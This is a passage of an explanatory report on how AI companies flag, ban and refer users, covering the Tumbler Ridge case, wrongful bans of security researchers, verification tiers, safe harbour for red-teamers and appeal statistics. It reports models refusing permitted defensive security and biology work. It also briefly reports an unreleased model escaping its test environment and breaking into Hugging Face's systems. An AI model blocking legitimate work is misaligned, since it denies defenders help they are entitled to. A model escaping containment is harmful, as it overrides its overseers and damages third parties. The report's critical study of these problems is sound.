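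O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had found the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral to police.

The decision does not seem to have been easy. The posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in insauga's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026). The policy researchers Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times, and that employees debated contacting the police before leadership decided the case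 fell short of the threshold.

The ban did little to limit the attacker's access to ChatGPT, and even an effective ban would not have taken away a gun. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching returning users had missed.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A risk must still be imminent and credible, but reviewers can now decide that it is even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the same account today, it would report it. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use for violence.

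O'Leary dated the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI adopted them before the shooting. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date, and that it did not refer the account to the police until after the attack. If the criteria did change before the shooting, the company apparently did not apply them to accounts it had already banned. That would have been an easy way to find more cases, since reviewers had already read the conversations.

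The Canadian authorities were not satisfied with voluntary changes. Federal ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not act quickly, according to The Logic. In September 2026 British Columbia sued the company in California over its failure to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The documents might help settle how clear the warning signs were in June 2025.

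Judging whether the old threshold was wrong requires evidence from more than one account. The attacker's conversations look like an obvious warning now because everyone knows what followed. OpenAI's reviewers saw that account among others with violent content, and the public does not know how many of those looked just as alarming but led to no attack. If there were five, failing to report them was a serious mistake, but if there were 50,000, reporting every one would have overwhelmed the police with false alarms.

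### Should AI companies report more?

One reason to report more users to the police is that a ban does little to prevent violence. Suppose that an attack is as bad as 5,000 wrongful bans, or a million units on the scale of the penalty table. If a ban has a 1% chance of preventing the attack, it is better than doing nothing once the probability of an attack exceeds about 2%. If a police report has a 20% chance of preventing it, reporting is better than doing nothing above about 1%, even though a report harms an innocent person ten times as much as a ban. A company could therefore have reason to report possible violence on weaker evidence than it would need to ban someone.

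Police may also know things the company does not, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before. They can use this to clear innocent people as well as to find dangerous ones. A company that waits until it is nearly certain to report someone keeps the case from the people best able to judge it.

Another question is who should make these decisions. Companies make them in private and have commercial reasons not to become known for reporting their customers. Owen and Hayes want Canada to bring chatbots under a revised online harms law. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that restricting who can use chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour.

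The case for reporting less rests on base rates. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who meet a looser standard would attack someone, and that a report still has a 20% chance of preventing the attack. The company would have to report 5,000 people to prevent one attack, and 4,995 of them would never have hurt anyone. At 2,000 units each, the harm to those people would be about ten million units, ten times the harm prevented.

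Extra reports can also make the good ones less useful. BKA officials are already overwhelmed by the number they receive, according to heise online, and alarm fatigue could make officers take later reports less seriously. The 20% chance of prevention would then fall as the number of reports rose.

Users would also change their behaviour. Someone with violent thoughts might tell a chatbot about them because the conversation is private, and might stop if it could lead to a police visit. The company could then no longer detect the risk or direct that person to help. People with a real plan have the most reason to switch to a model they can run on their own computer, where no company monitors their conversations.

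A company also can't easily find the right balance by responding to criticism. A missed attacker leads to headlines and lawsuits, while a family that the police visited unnecessarily probably won't even know which of its conversations prompted the visit. After a case like Tumbler Ridge, almost all the pressure is to report more.

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens after a report. If the police only checked their records, and this caused an innocent person 20 units of harm instead of 2,000, the 4,995 mistaken reports would cause about 100,000 units, a tenth of the harm prevented. If every report led to armed officers searching a home, few people would accept 5,000 searches to stop one attack. Police reports therefore need their own scale of responses, from a records check or a visit from a mental health worker up to a search.

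Canada has considered adding a step before the police become involved. According to CIPPIC, talks between the AI minister and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly centred on letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This would move the decision from the company to the experts and could spare many innocent people an investigation. However, the experts would still have to read those people's private conversations. They would also need to learn how past cases turned out to know whether their threshold was too low or too high.

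## Who is wrongly flagged, and what it costs them

Wrongful flags fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security testers, malware analysts and virologists. Even a rule that requires several flags does little to protect them.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

In the report's first example, a request to check a company's servers for a security flaw can come from the company's own staff or from an intruder. The staff have permission and want to protect the servers, but the conversation may not show either fact.

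Company rules depend on these missing facts. OpenAI defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, and counts dual-use activities only if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond it. In *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy does not prohibit security research on systems the user owns or operates, and that a blocked request is not in itself a violation. Cornelißen says the difficulty is that a filter can detect requests that look like an attack but cannot identify who owns the project.

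A classifier can therefore label a text correctly and still lead the company to the wrong decision about the user. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a cybersecurity recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in candidates' résumés for offensive security jobs. OpenAI gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason and rejected an appeal. This is one side's account, and the recruiter is guessing at the cause, but the guess is plausible because résumés for these jobs largely list attack techniques.

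Users can try to supply the missing facts themselves. Cornelißen advises them to explain that they are defending their own project, which should work better than a terse request to find security holes. But *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models were more likely to refuse prompts that stated the user's authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the "blue team", the defending side. The paper examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models were also more likely to refuse prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

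One possible explanation is that attackers claim permission more often than honest users do. If 20% of honest testers and 60% of attackers say they are authorised, the claim triples the odds that the user is an attacker, even though the honest testers are telling the truth. Anyone can type the claim, so it is poor evidence of innocence.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical content rather than the user's intent. They score how much the answer would contribute to an attack, the risk it would create, its technical complexity, its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users can be expected to ask for it, which works like a base rate. They argue that this method resolves inconsistencies in how current models behave, and that organisations can adjust it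 to the risk they are willing to take.

This approach suits blocked replies better than bans. A company could stop its chatbot from giving anyone a working attack on a power grid, and it would not need to know anything about the person asking. A ban is a judgement about that person, so it requires evidence of intent or authorisation that the technical content may not provide.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to the company's strongest cybersecurity models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it was a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough when the same skills can help or harm. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such models.

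### A ban for taking apart a television

In October 2026 a security researcher known online as @log4j was using OpenAI's Codex to reverse engineer a Samsung television, that is, to work out how it functioned by examining it without the manufacturer's source code. The researcher owned the television, a 2025 model, did the work locally, and published it two days before the ban. The fullest account is *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

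On 23 October OpenAI told the researcher that it had deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher lost about $500 of credit and a number of saved usage resets, and denied ever using OpenAI's models to hunt for vulnerabilities with malicious intent or to build exploits, the programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

The ban drew wide criticism from programmers. Three days later the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied publicly that "these blocks are mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He wrote that Codex users were free to reverse engineer things and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. On 3 November, eleven days after the ban, OpenAI emailed the researcher to say that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. It apologised and restored access. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI did not mention reverse engineering in the email or say whether it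 had changed any policy.

This is as clear a case of wrongful enforcement as the public is likely to see, because OpenAI admitted the mistake. The company has not said what triggered the flag or whether a person reviewed the account before the ban. It is also unclear why the researcher had to wait eight more days after an engineer acknowledged that such blocks were mostly accidental. The publicity may have helped, and a user with no audience might have waited longer or never got the account back.

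Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that several people received warnings or restrictions after asking Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. They were part of a brief trend of using AI to install new software on smart televisions, revive gadgets abandoned by their manufacturers and remove advertising that tracks viewers. Claude users also ran into safety checks, which blocked the same kind of work but did not ban them.

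Koebler argues that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of their own devices. OpenAI's apology fits the company's own explanation better than Koebler's, since a company that wanted to stop reverse engineering would be unlikely to have invited the researcher back. Koebler's argument is stronger in the case of Anthropic, which, according to 凤凰网, has confirmed that Claude Code refuses to clone games. A block under that rule is not a detection error, even if the user's purpose is harmless, so better classifiers would not prevent it.

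### Blocks that stopped defensive work

In November 2026 a software engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was responsible for. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer's angry blog post about it, says Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then blocked the work. The engineer kept the account and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. GLM 5.3 demonstrated that the flaw was real, helped fix it and confirmed that the fix worked.

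The post also describes a more general difficulty. When someone publishes code that exploits a flaw in widely used software, the engineer needs to know whether an attacker could adapt it to the company's own service. The most direct way to find out is to try adapting it, as an attacker would. Claude refused to help and suggested an older model, which raised similar objections.

Wrongful blocks do more harm during an attack. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test. Citing Hugging Face's report, Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* that when Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the intrusion with AI, Claude Opus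 and Claude Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit almost the same as using one.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the same open-weight model, on its own machines. The model decoded encrypted parts of the attack and rebuilt a timeline of about 17,000 actions. *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, says the switch delayed the response but not by how long. Hugging Face could switch quickly because its business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital or small manufacturer under attack might have nobody who knows how to make the switch.

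Again, nobody lost an account. But for an investigator responding to an ongoing break-in, a refusal that lasts an hour could do more damage than a week's suspension at a quiet time. The earlier scale of penalties ranked a blocked reply as far less harmful to an innocent user than a suspension, which is reasonable on average but can be badly wrong in an emergency.

### How often this happens

These cases show that the errors occur, but not how often. People post about a ban when they are angry or want help, and journalists pick the most striking examples. Cornelißen notes that the blocked engineer's post received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News. That suggests many readers cared about the problem, but the post describes one person's experience. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rate of wrongful bans for security workers or biologists, and there seems to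 be no representative survey of either group.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* is better evidence because it starts from a defined set of requests. The competition had authorised the students' defensive work, so the model was wrong to refuse to help with it. However, the study measured refusals, not flags or bans, and students in a contest may phrase their questions differently from professionals.

There is even less evidence about biologists. The closest thing to a measured rate is from SecureBio's test, in which GPT-6 Astra failed to answer 4.7% of harmless biology requests. A research task takes many requests, and if refusals were independent, a biologist who made 20 requests like those in the test would have a 62% chance of at least one refusal. The test requests were not a random sample of biologists' work, so the true figure could be much lower. Anthropic's decision to loosen Claude Fable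 5's biology safeguards is further evidence that false positives had been common, but it doesn't show how many biologists they affected.

Customers could produce better numbers. Cisco Talos recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse legitimate requests. If several hundred teams did this and pooled the results, the public would have a false positive rate for the group that suffers most from the errors, though it would still leave out people who have stopped making such requests.

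### Research that nobody starts

Bans can deter even people who are never banned. Suppose losing an account would cost a freelance researcher $10,000 in work, and the answer to a borderline question is worth $5. The researcher should avoid the question if asking it raises the chance of a ban by more than 1 in 2,000. Few people would do this calculation, but someone who has read about the Samsung case may well decide not to ask. A detector with a very low error rate could therefore still discourage a great deal of legitimate work.

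This chilling effect is difficult to measure because an abandoned project usually leaves no trace. Koebler reports that Decomp.wtf, a project that made it easier to reverse engineer software and games, shut down at about the time the restrictions tightened. The restrictions may have contributed, but projects close for many reasons. A survey could ask researchers which topics they avoid and why, and compare people who depend on one company's model with people who have an alternative.

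Other users switch to a different model. Koebler found reverse engineers moving to open-weight models, as the blocked engineer and Hugging Face did. By switching, Hugging Face also avoided sending the attackers' data and its own stolen credentials to an outside company. Cornelißen thinks a locally run model may be the better choice for sensitive security work in any case.

But no AI company monitors these users once they have moved, and attackers can move too. Cisco Talos says state-sponsored groups switched to models they host themselves after AI companies banned them, which limits how much harm those bans prevented.

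The departures can also make a company's statistics misleading. If half of the security researchers left a service, the number of wrongful bans among them would fall by about half, even though the classifier had not improved. To know whether its safeguards had improved, a company would have to follow the same group of users over time and count those who left.

### Verified access at Anthropic

AI companies' main remedy is to verify a user's identity and then loosen the safeguards. A passport or a company's registration provides evidence that a typed claim of authorisation can't, because it is harder to fake.

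Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since 6 October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
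| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | No target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Varies |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Varies |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, although an organisation that already has an exemption for certain models can keep that exemption for internal work. Cornelißen considers data retention the most delicate condition, because the conversations may describe unfixed flaws in a company's own product. The programme also requires multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December 2026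 it will no longer accept long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model.

Red Team Access has stricter requirements. The organisation must run background checks and control its staff's devices and outgoing network traffic. An established testing firm can prove itself with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been a registered business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access jointly with the US government.

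The tiers greatly affect what the model will do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of 50 tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for unverified users. They blocked 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards.

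These rates show how little the Defense tier changes for someone whose legitimate work resembles the tasks in the test. They are not false positive rates, since Anthropic intends to block most offensive work in that tier. An independent penetration tester can apply only for Defense Access, and would still have been blocked on 46 of the 50 tasks. Working for clients requires a further approval, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. These rules don't properly cover users like the consultant with ten clients in the earlier example, whose repeated requests looked like an attack.

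Anthropic warns that even approved users may be refused work their tier allows, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified tester who also works in biology still faces the usual biology safeguards.

### Verified access at OpenAI

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is signing in. They can then no longer sign in with a password or use ordinary email recovery. OpenAI warns that someone who loses every key and recovery code may never regain access.

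In return, Blue users get fewer refusals on some models, but not on the strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which keep their standard safeguards. Individuals can't apply for Red. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check and still face the same refusals on OpenAI's best models as an unverified user. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue users on Astra, the previous version.

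Blue probably would not have covered the Samsung researcher. OpenAI's overview lists reverse engineering with penetration testing under authorised offensive testing, and does not name it among Blue's intended uses. Yet Gogineni said ordinary Codex users were free to do reverse engineering. A researcher who read both statements could reasonably be unsure whether the work needed special permission.

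Some applicants fail for reasons that have little to do with trustworthiness. Daybreak isn't available in every region. In another forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a defender who had held access since April writes that the required security settings did not work with a work email address. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, which then failed verification. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in South Korea says that scans of a national identity card failed repeatedly and that the system then would not start another check, even with a new passport.

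Support staff told the Korean applicant that they could neither override the result nor reveal the criteria. That matches OpenAI's written rules, which in August 2026 allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. OpenAI now says the system may offer another attempt. OpenAI also removed some approved Blue users' access because of its own technical error. It apologised but told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

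### How much verification can help

With a false positive rate of 1%, the million security accounts in the earlier example would produce 450 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. If the company verified half of the innocent users and ignored their flags, and no attacker passed verification, about 5,000 wrong flags would remain and precision would rise only from 4% to 8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to verify more than 95% of the innocent users.

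The real effect could be better than this, because the people with the most flags have the most reason to apply. It could also be worse if attackers pass the checks with stolen documents or take over a verified account. Requiring a physical key makes a takeover harder, and retaining data lets the company look for misuse by people it has approved.

Verification also makes the remaining unverified accounts more likely to be malicious. At first, one security account in 2,000 is malicious. Once half of the innocent users have verified, the share among unverified accounts doubles to one in 1,000. Someone who can't verify because of their country, their employer's email system or a faulty scan of an identity card now looks twice as suspicious, even though they have done nothing differently. Companies that introduce verification should therefore be careful about treating its absence as a warning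 sign.

The calculation also assumes that verification protects users from wrongful bans, which neither company promises in its published terms. Their programmes reduce refusals and blocks, but usage policies still apply in full. A company could reduce the risk of wrongful bans by requiring human review before it bans a verified user, since it would already know who the person was and what work to expect.

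### The safe harbour proposal

Verified access helps people who use a model for security work on other systems. Researchers who test the AI model itself have a different problem, because their job is to look for ways around its safeguards, which usually breaks the company's rules.

In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect those researchers from account suspension. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

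Attackers could claim to be researchers, so the proposal was to let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies, or to give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. An outside body would also prevent a company from choosing its own critics or cutting off a researcher who had published something embarrassing.

Legal safe harbours for AI researchers have made more progress than technical ones. In early 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it binds only the organisations that adopt it. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against circumventing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came largely from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. A promise not to sue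 has the same limitation, because a company can still end a research project by closing the researcher's account.

Today's verification programmes vet people in advance, but the company decides whom to approve. The programmes cover authorised work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, so they don't cover researchers who probe Claude or ChatGPT for weaknesses without permission. If the company bans these researchers by mistake, they have no outside body to vouch for them and depend on the company's own appeal process.

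## Appeals and what overturned bans reveal

Most wrongly banned users can regain access only through the company's own appeal process. Successful appeals are also the main public evidence of mistaken bans. Anthropic publishes its appeal figures every six months, but they are not enough to work out how many of its bans were wrong.

### How an appeal works

The appeals process starts when the company notifies the user of the ban and gives a reason, which may be only a category. OpenAI gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason to both the researcher who took apart a television and the recruiter who pasted in résumés. A category identifies the rule but not the conversation that led to the ban, so a user with thousands of conversations has to guess what to explain.

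To appeal a ban by Anthropic, the user must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. The company's Safeguards team can then investigate, but it also designs the detection systems, so it is checking its own work. Anthropic sets no deadline for a reply and warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch. Users whose organisation is on hold can click a button to request a review, and those who have received only a warning can contest it by email.

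A banned user may want to look through old conversations for whatever caused the ban. Anthropic lets banned users export their data but may restrict the export depending on the violation, so people accused of the most serious misuse could have the least material for an appeal. A security tester might do better to send a contract that proves the work was authorised.

If the reviewer upholds the ban, the user may have no further appeal within the company. If the reviewer reverses it, the user gets the account back, but by then a subscription may have run unused for weeks, or a freelancer may have missed a deadline. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that loses a case before an outside dispute body must repay the user's reasonable expenses for the dispute, but not income lost because of the ban.

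### Anthropic's figures since 2024

The table shows Anthropic's published totals and the percentages that follow from them.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
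| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, but reversals rose 25-fold, so the *overturn rate*, the share of appeals that end in a reversal, more than tripled.

Anthropic (2026) does not explain this change, which could have several causes. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A single faulty rule could also have banned thousands of people whose accounts the company later restored together. Or a larger share of bans may have been for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as opening an account in an unsupported country.

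The earlier periods may not be fully comparable either. Anthropic mentioned only Usage Policy violations when describing its bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and, in its next half-yearly update, for the first half of 2025. Its January 2026 update also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and supported-region rules. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban, or it may have described the same count more fully.

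### Why neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans

Anthropic's latest figures leave the share of wrongful bans uncertain. Applying the 10.6% rate to all 11.4 million bans gives 1.2 million wrongful ones, while counting only the reversals gives 42,000, or 0.37% of bans. The two estimates differ by a factor of 29.

Assuming reviewers made no mistakes, the higher figure would be right if wrongly banned users were as likely to appeal as other banned users, and the lower figure would be right if every wrongly banned user appealed. Neither assumption about who appeals is realistic.

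People who know they did nothing wrong have a better reason to appeal, especially if they pay for the service or depend on it. This suggests that appeals contain a higher share of wrongful bans than the other 11 million bans do, and that the estimate of 1.2 million is too high. But some innocent people will not bother to appeal. Someone who used a free account twice may switch to another chatbot instead. A spammer with hundreds of accounts might also appeal every ban automatically.

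The next table shows how much depends on the unknown appeal rate among wrongly banned users. Every entry is consistent with Anthropic's totals for the first half of 2026 if reviewers never restored a guilty user's account.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans, if reviewers reverse all that reach them | Wrongful bans, if reviewers reverse half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 (0.4% of bans) | 84,000 (0.7%) |
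| 50% | 84,000 (0.7%) | 168,000 (1.5%) |
| 10% | 420,000 (3.7%) | 840,000 (7.4%) |
| 3.5%, the average for all bans | 1.2 million (10.6%) | 2.4 million (21%) |

Reviewers also restore some accounts that did break the rules, so the 42,000 reversals are not a firm minimum for the number of wrongful bans. If reviewers recognised every innocent user who appealed but were also persuaded by 5% of the guilty users who appealed, about 23,000 of the restored accounts would belong to innocent users and the other 19,000 to people who had broken the rules.

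The totals also combine bans made for very different reasons, so the overturn rate for misuse bans could be far from 10.6%. Suppose 300,000 appeals concerned unsupported regions and 98,000 concerned misuse. If the published 42,000 reversals were 40,000 regional bans and 2,000 misuse bans, the overturn rate for misuse would be 2%. If they were 12,000 regional bans and 30,000 misuse bans, it would be 31%, which would be alarming for security testers and biologists.

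The numbers of bans, appeals and restored accounts reported for one period may not describe the same people. A user banned in late June might appeal in July and get the account back in August. The count of appeals may include several from one person, and a company that discovers its own mistake can restore accounts without an appeal.

The overturn rate is still useful as a warning. X, the social media company, monitors its automated rules after launch and investigates if complaint or overturn rates change significantly. It can do this without knowing the true error rate. A rise from 3.3% to 10.6% would be a good reason for Anthropic to find out which of its rules produced the extra reversals.

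### Reviewing a random sample of bans

A company could estimate how many of its bans are wrongful by reviewing a random sample of all bans, whether or not the users appealed, so that the result doesn't depend on who chooses to complain. If reviewers examined 1,000 random bans and found 30 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0% to 4.3%. For 11.4 million bans, that is between about 230,000 and 490,000 wrongful ones, a far narrower range than in the table above.

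The work is manageable. If two people each spent ten minutes on every case, 1,000 cases would take about 330 hours, or a month for two full-time staff.

The reviews should be blind to the company's decisions. Reviewers who know that every account they see was banned may look for a justification. The company should therefore hide the classifier's score and the result of any appeal, and mix in accounts that it investigated but left open. Two reviewers should judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

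The company should also sample each reason for a ban separately. If one ban in 1,000 concerned biological weapons, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one such case, too few to estimate how often biologists lose their accounts by mistake. Drawing 1,000 bans from each category would provide enough cases, and the company could then weight the results to estimate the overall rate of mistaken bans.

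Anthropic already publishes a breakdown of its child abuse reports to NCMEC by detection method. It made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. The same page gives bans only as a single total.

Reviewers' own mistakes matter more when wrongful bans are rare. Suppose 2% of bans are wrong, and reviewers recognise 90% of those but also mistake 5% of correct bans for wrongful ones. They would call 6.7% of the sample wrongful, more than three times the true share. If the company knows both of the reviewers' error rates, it can correct for them:

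true share = (measured share − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = (6.7% − 5%) / 85% = 2%

It could estimate those error rates by slipping in cases where it already knows the answer, such as accounts its own staff used for simulated attacks and accounts of testers whose contracts it has checked.

Even if reviewers all agreed, they could not tell from a conversation alone whether a client had authorised the work. The company would have to ask some of the sampled users for evidence and report unresolved cases separately. Many users would not reply, but it would still be useful to know if a high share of bans could not be resolved.

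This exercise measures the precision of bans. Estimating how much misuse escapes them requires a separate sample, of accounts that were never flagged.

### Errors that came out in other ways

Some mistaken bans become public through a software fault or a viral post instead of an appeal. The best recent examples come from large platforms other than AI chatbots, and each shows a different weakness in the appeal process.

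Discord, a messaging service popular with gamers, wrongly banned thousands of users in 2026 over images with grid patterns. Its system looks for images similar to known illegal material. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that the banned images included chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft. One user said Discord had accused them of posting child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

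Discord expects its matching to produce false positives, so the system is supposed to pause uploads until a person has reviewed the image. *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行* (楊, 2026) reports that one bug made the system ban accounts immediately, and a second kept the bans in place even after a reviewer had cleared the image. The bugs affected about 8,200 accounts from May until early July, and another 200 over one weekend. Discord says it has restored them all.

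Discord's human reviewers correctly cleared the affected users, but the accounts stayed banned. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, dates the fault to about two months before it became widely known. A count of reviewers' decisions would have recorded these users as cleared while they were still locked out. Discord could have found the fault with a simple search for accounts that were both cleared and banned.

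*A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a mistake by Google that affected one person in November 2026. Noah, a developer with a large audience, lost a Google account while trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Millions of people saw the complaint, and a Google DeepMind employee promised a fix. Noah had the account back within a day, whereas the television researcher had waited eleven days for OpenAI.

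Google said the ban was a mistake by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts and had nothing to do with AI use. The company said someone who misuses Gemini or Antigravity normally gets a warning and then loses access only to that service. It also promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. That should help users who can prove who they are, but it doesn't address accusations such as asking a chatbot for malware, where the user's identity isn't in dispute.

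The developers who commented on the case were mainly worried about how much they could lose at once. A ban from Claude or Codex takes away a coding tool, while a ban from Google can also take away their email, photos and access to other services. Another developer complained that a frozen Google Payments account had stopped their advertising income and then their YouTube earnings. A company that sells many services can reduce the harm from its false positives, even without improving its detector, by confining each penalty to the service concerned.

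Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has automated much of its appeals process as well as its bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged Hanson's accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. It rejected the appeal a week later and ruled out any further review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

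Meta responds that its older tools were responsible for the five bans the New York Times asked about, and that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. The comparison may well be accurate, but Meta didn't give the error rate for human staff. If that rate were 10%, the AI's would be 8.7%, and if it were 1%, the AI's would be 0.87%.

Better average accuracy also doesn't make AI reliable at reviewing its own bans. A model that handles appeals may make the same mistakes as the model that issued the bans, as with the two stages of a cascade. An automated appeals process could then reject nearly everyone, and the low overturn rate would look like evidence that the bans were accurate.

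In another of Constantin's cases, Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. The case doesn't fit the usual categories because, if the hackers posted the material, the flag was correct about the accounts but wrong about their owner. A reviewer who looked only at the content would have upheld the ban. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees, all without success until the New York Times intervened.

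### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA gives banned users in the EU several rights, which depend on the kind of service. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) defines a *hosting service* as one that stores information for its users, and an *online platform* as a hosting service that also distributes that information to the public.

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
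| Publish a yearly report with the number of complaints and reversals, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation (Article 15) | All intermediary services except small firms |
| Give a clear and specific reason for suspending or closing an account, including the facts relied on and any use of automation (Article 17) | Hosting services |
| Offer free complaints for at least six months, decided under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means (Article 20) | Online platforms except small firms |
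| Deal in good faith with an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding (Article 21) | Online platforms except small firms |
| Assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to fundamental rights | Very large platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

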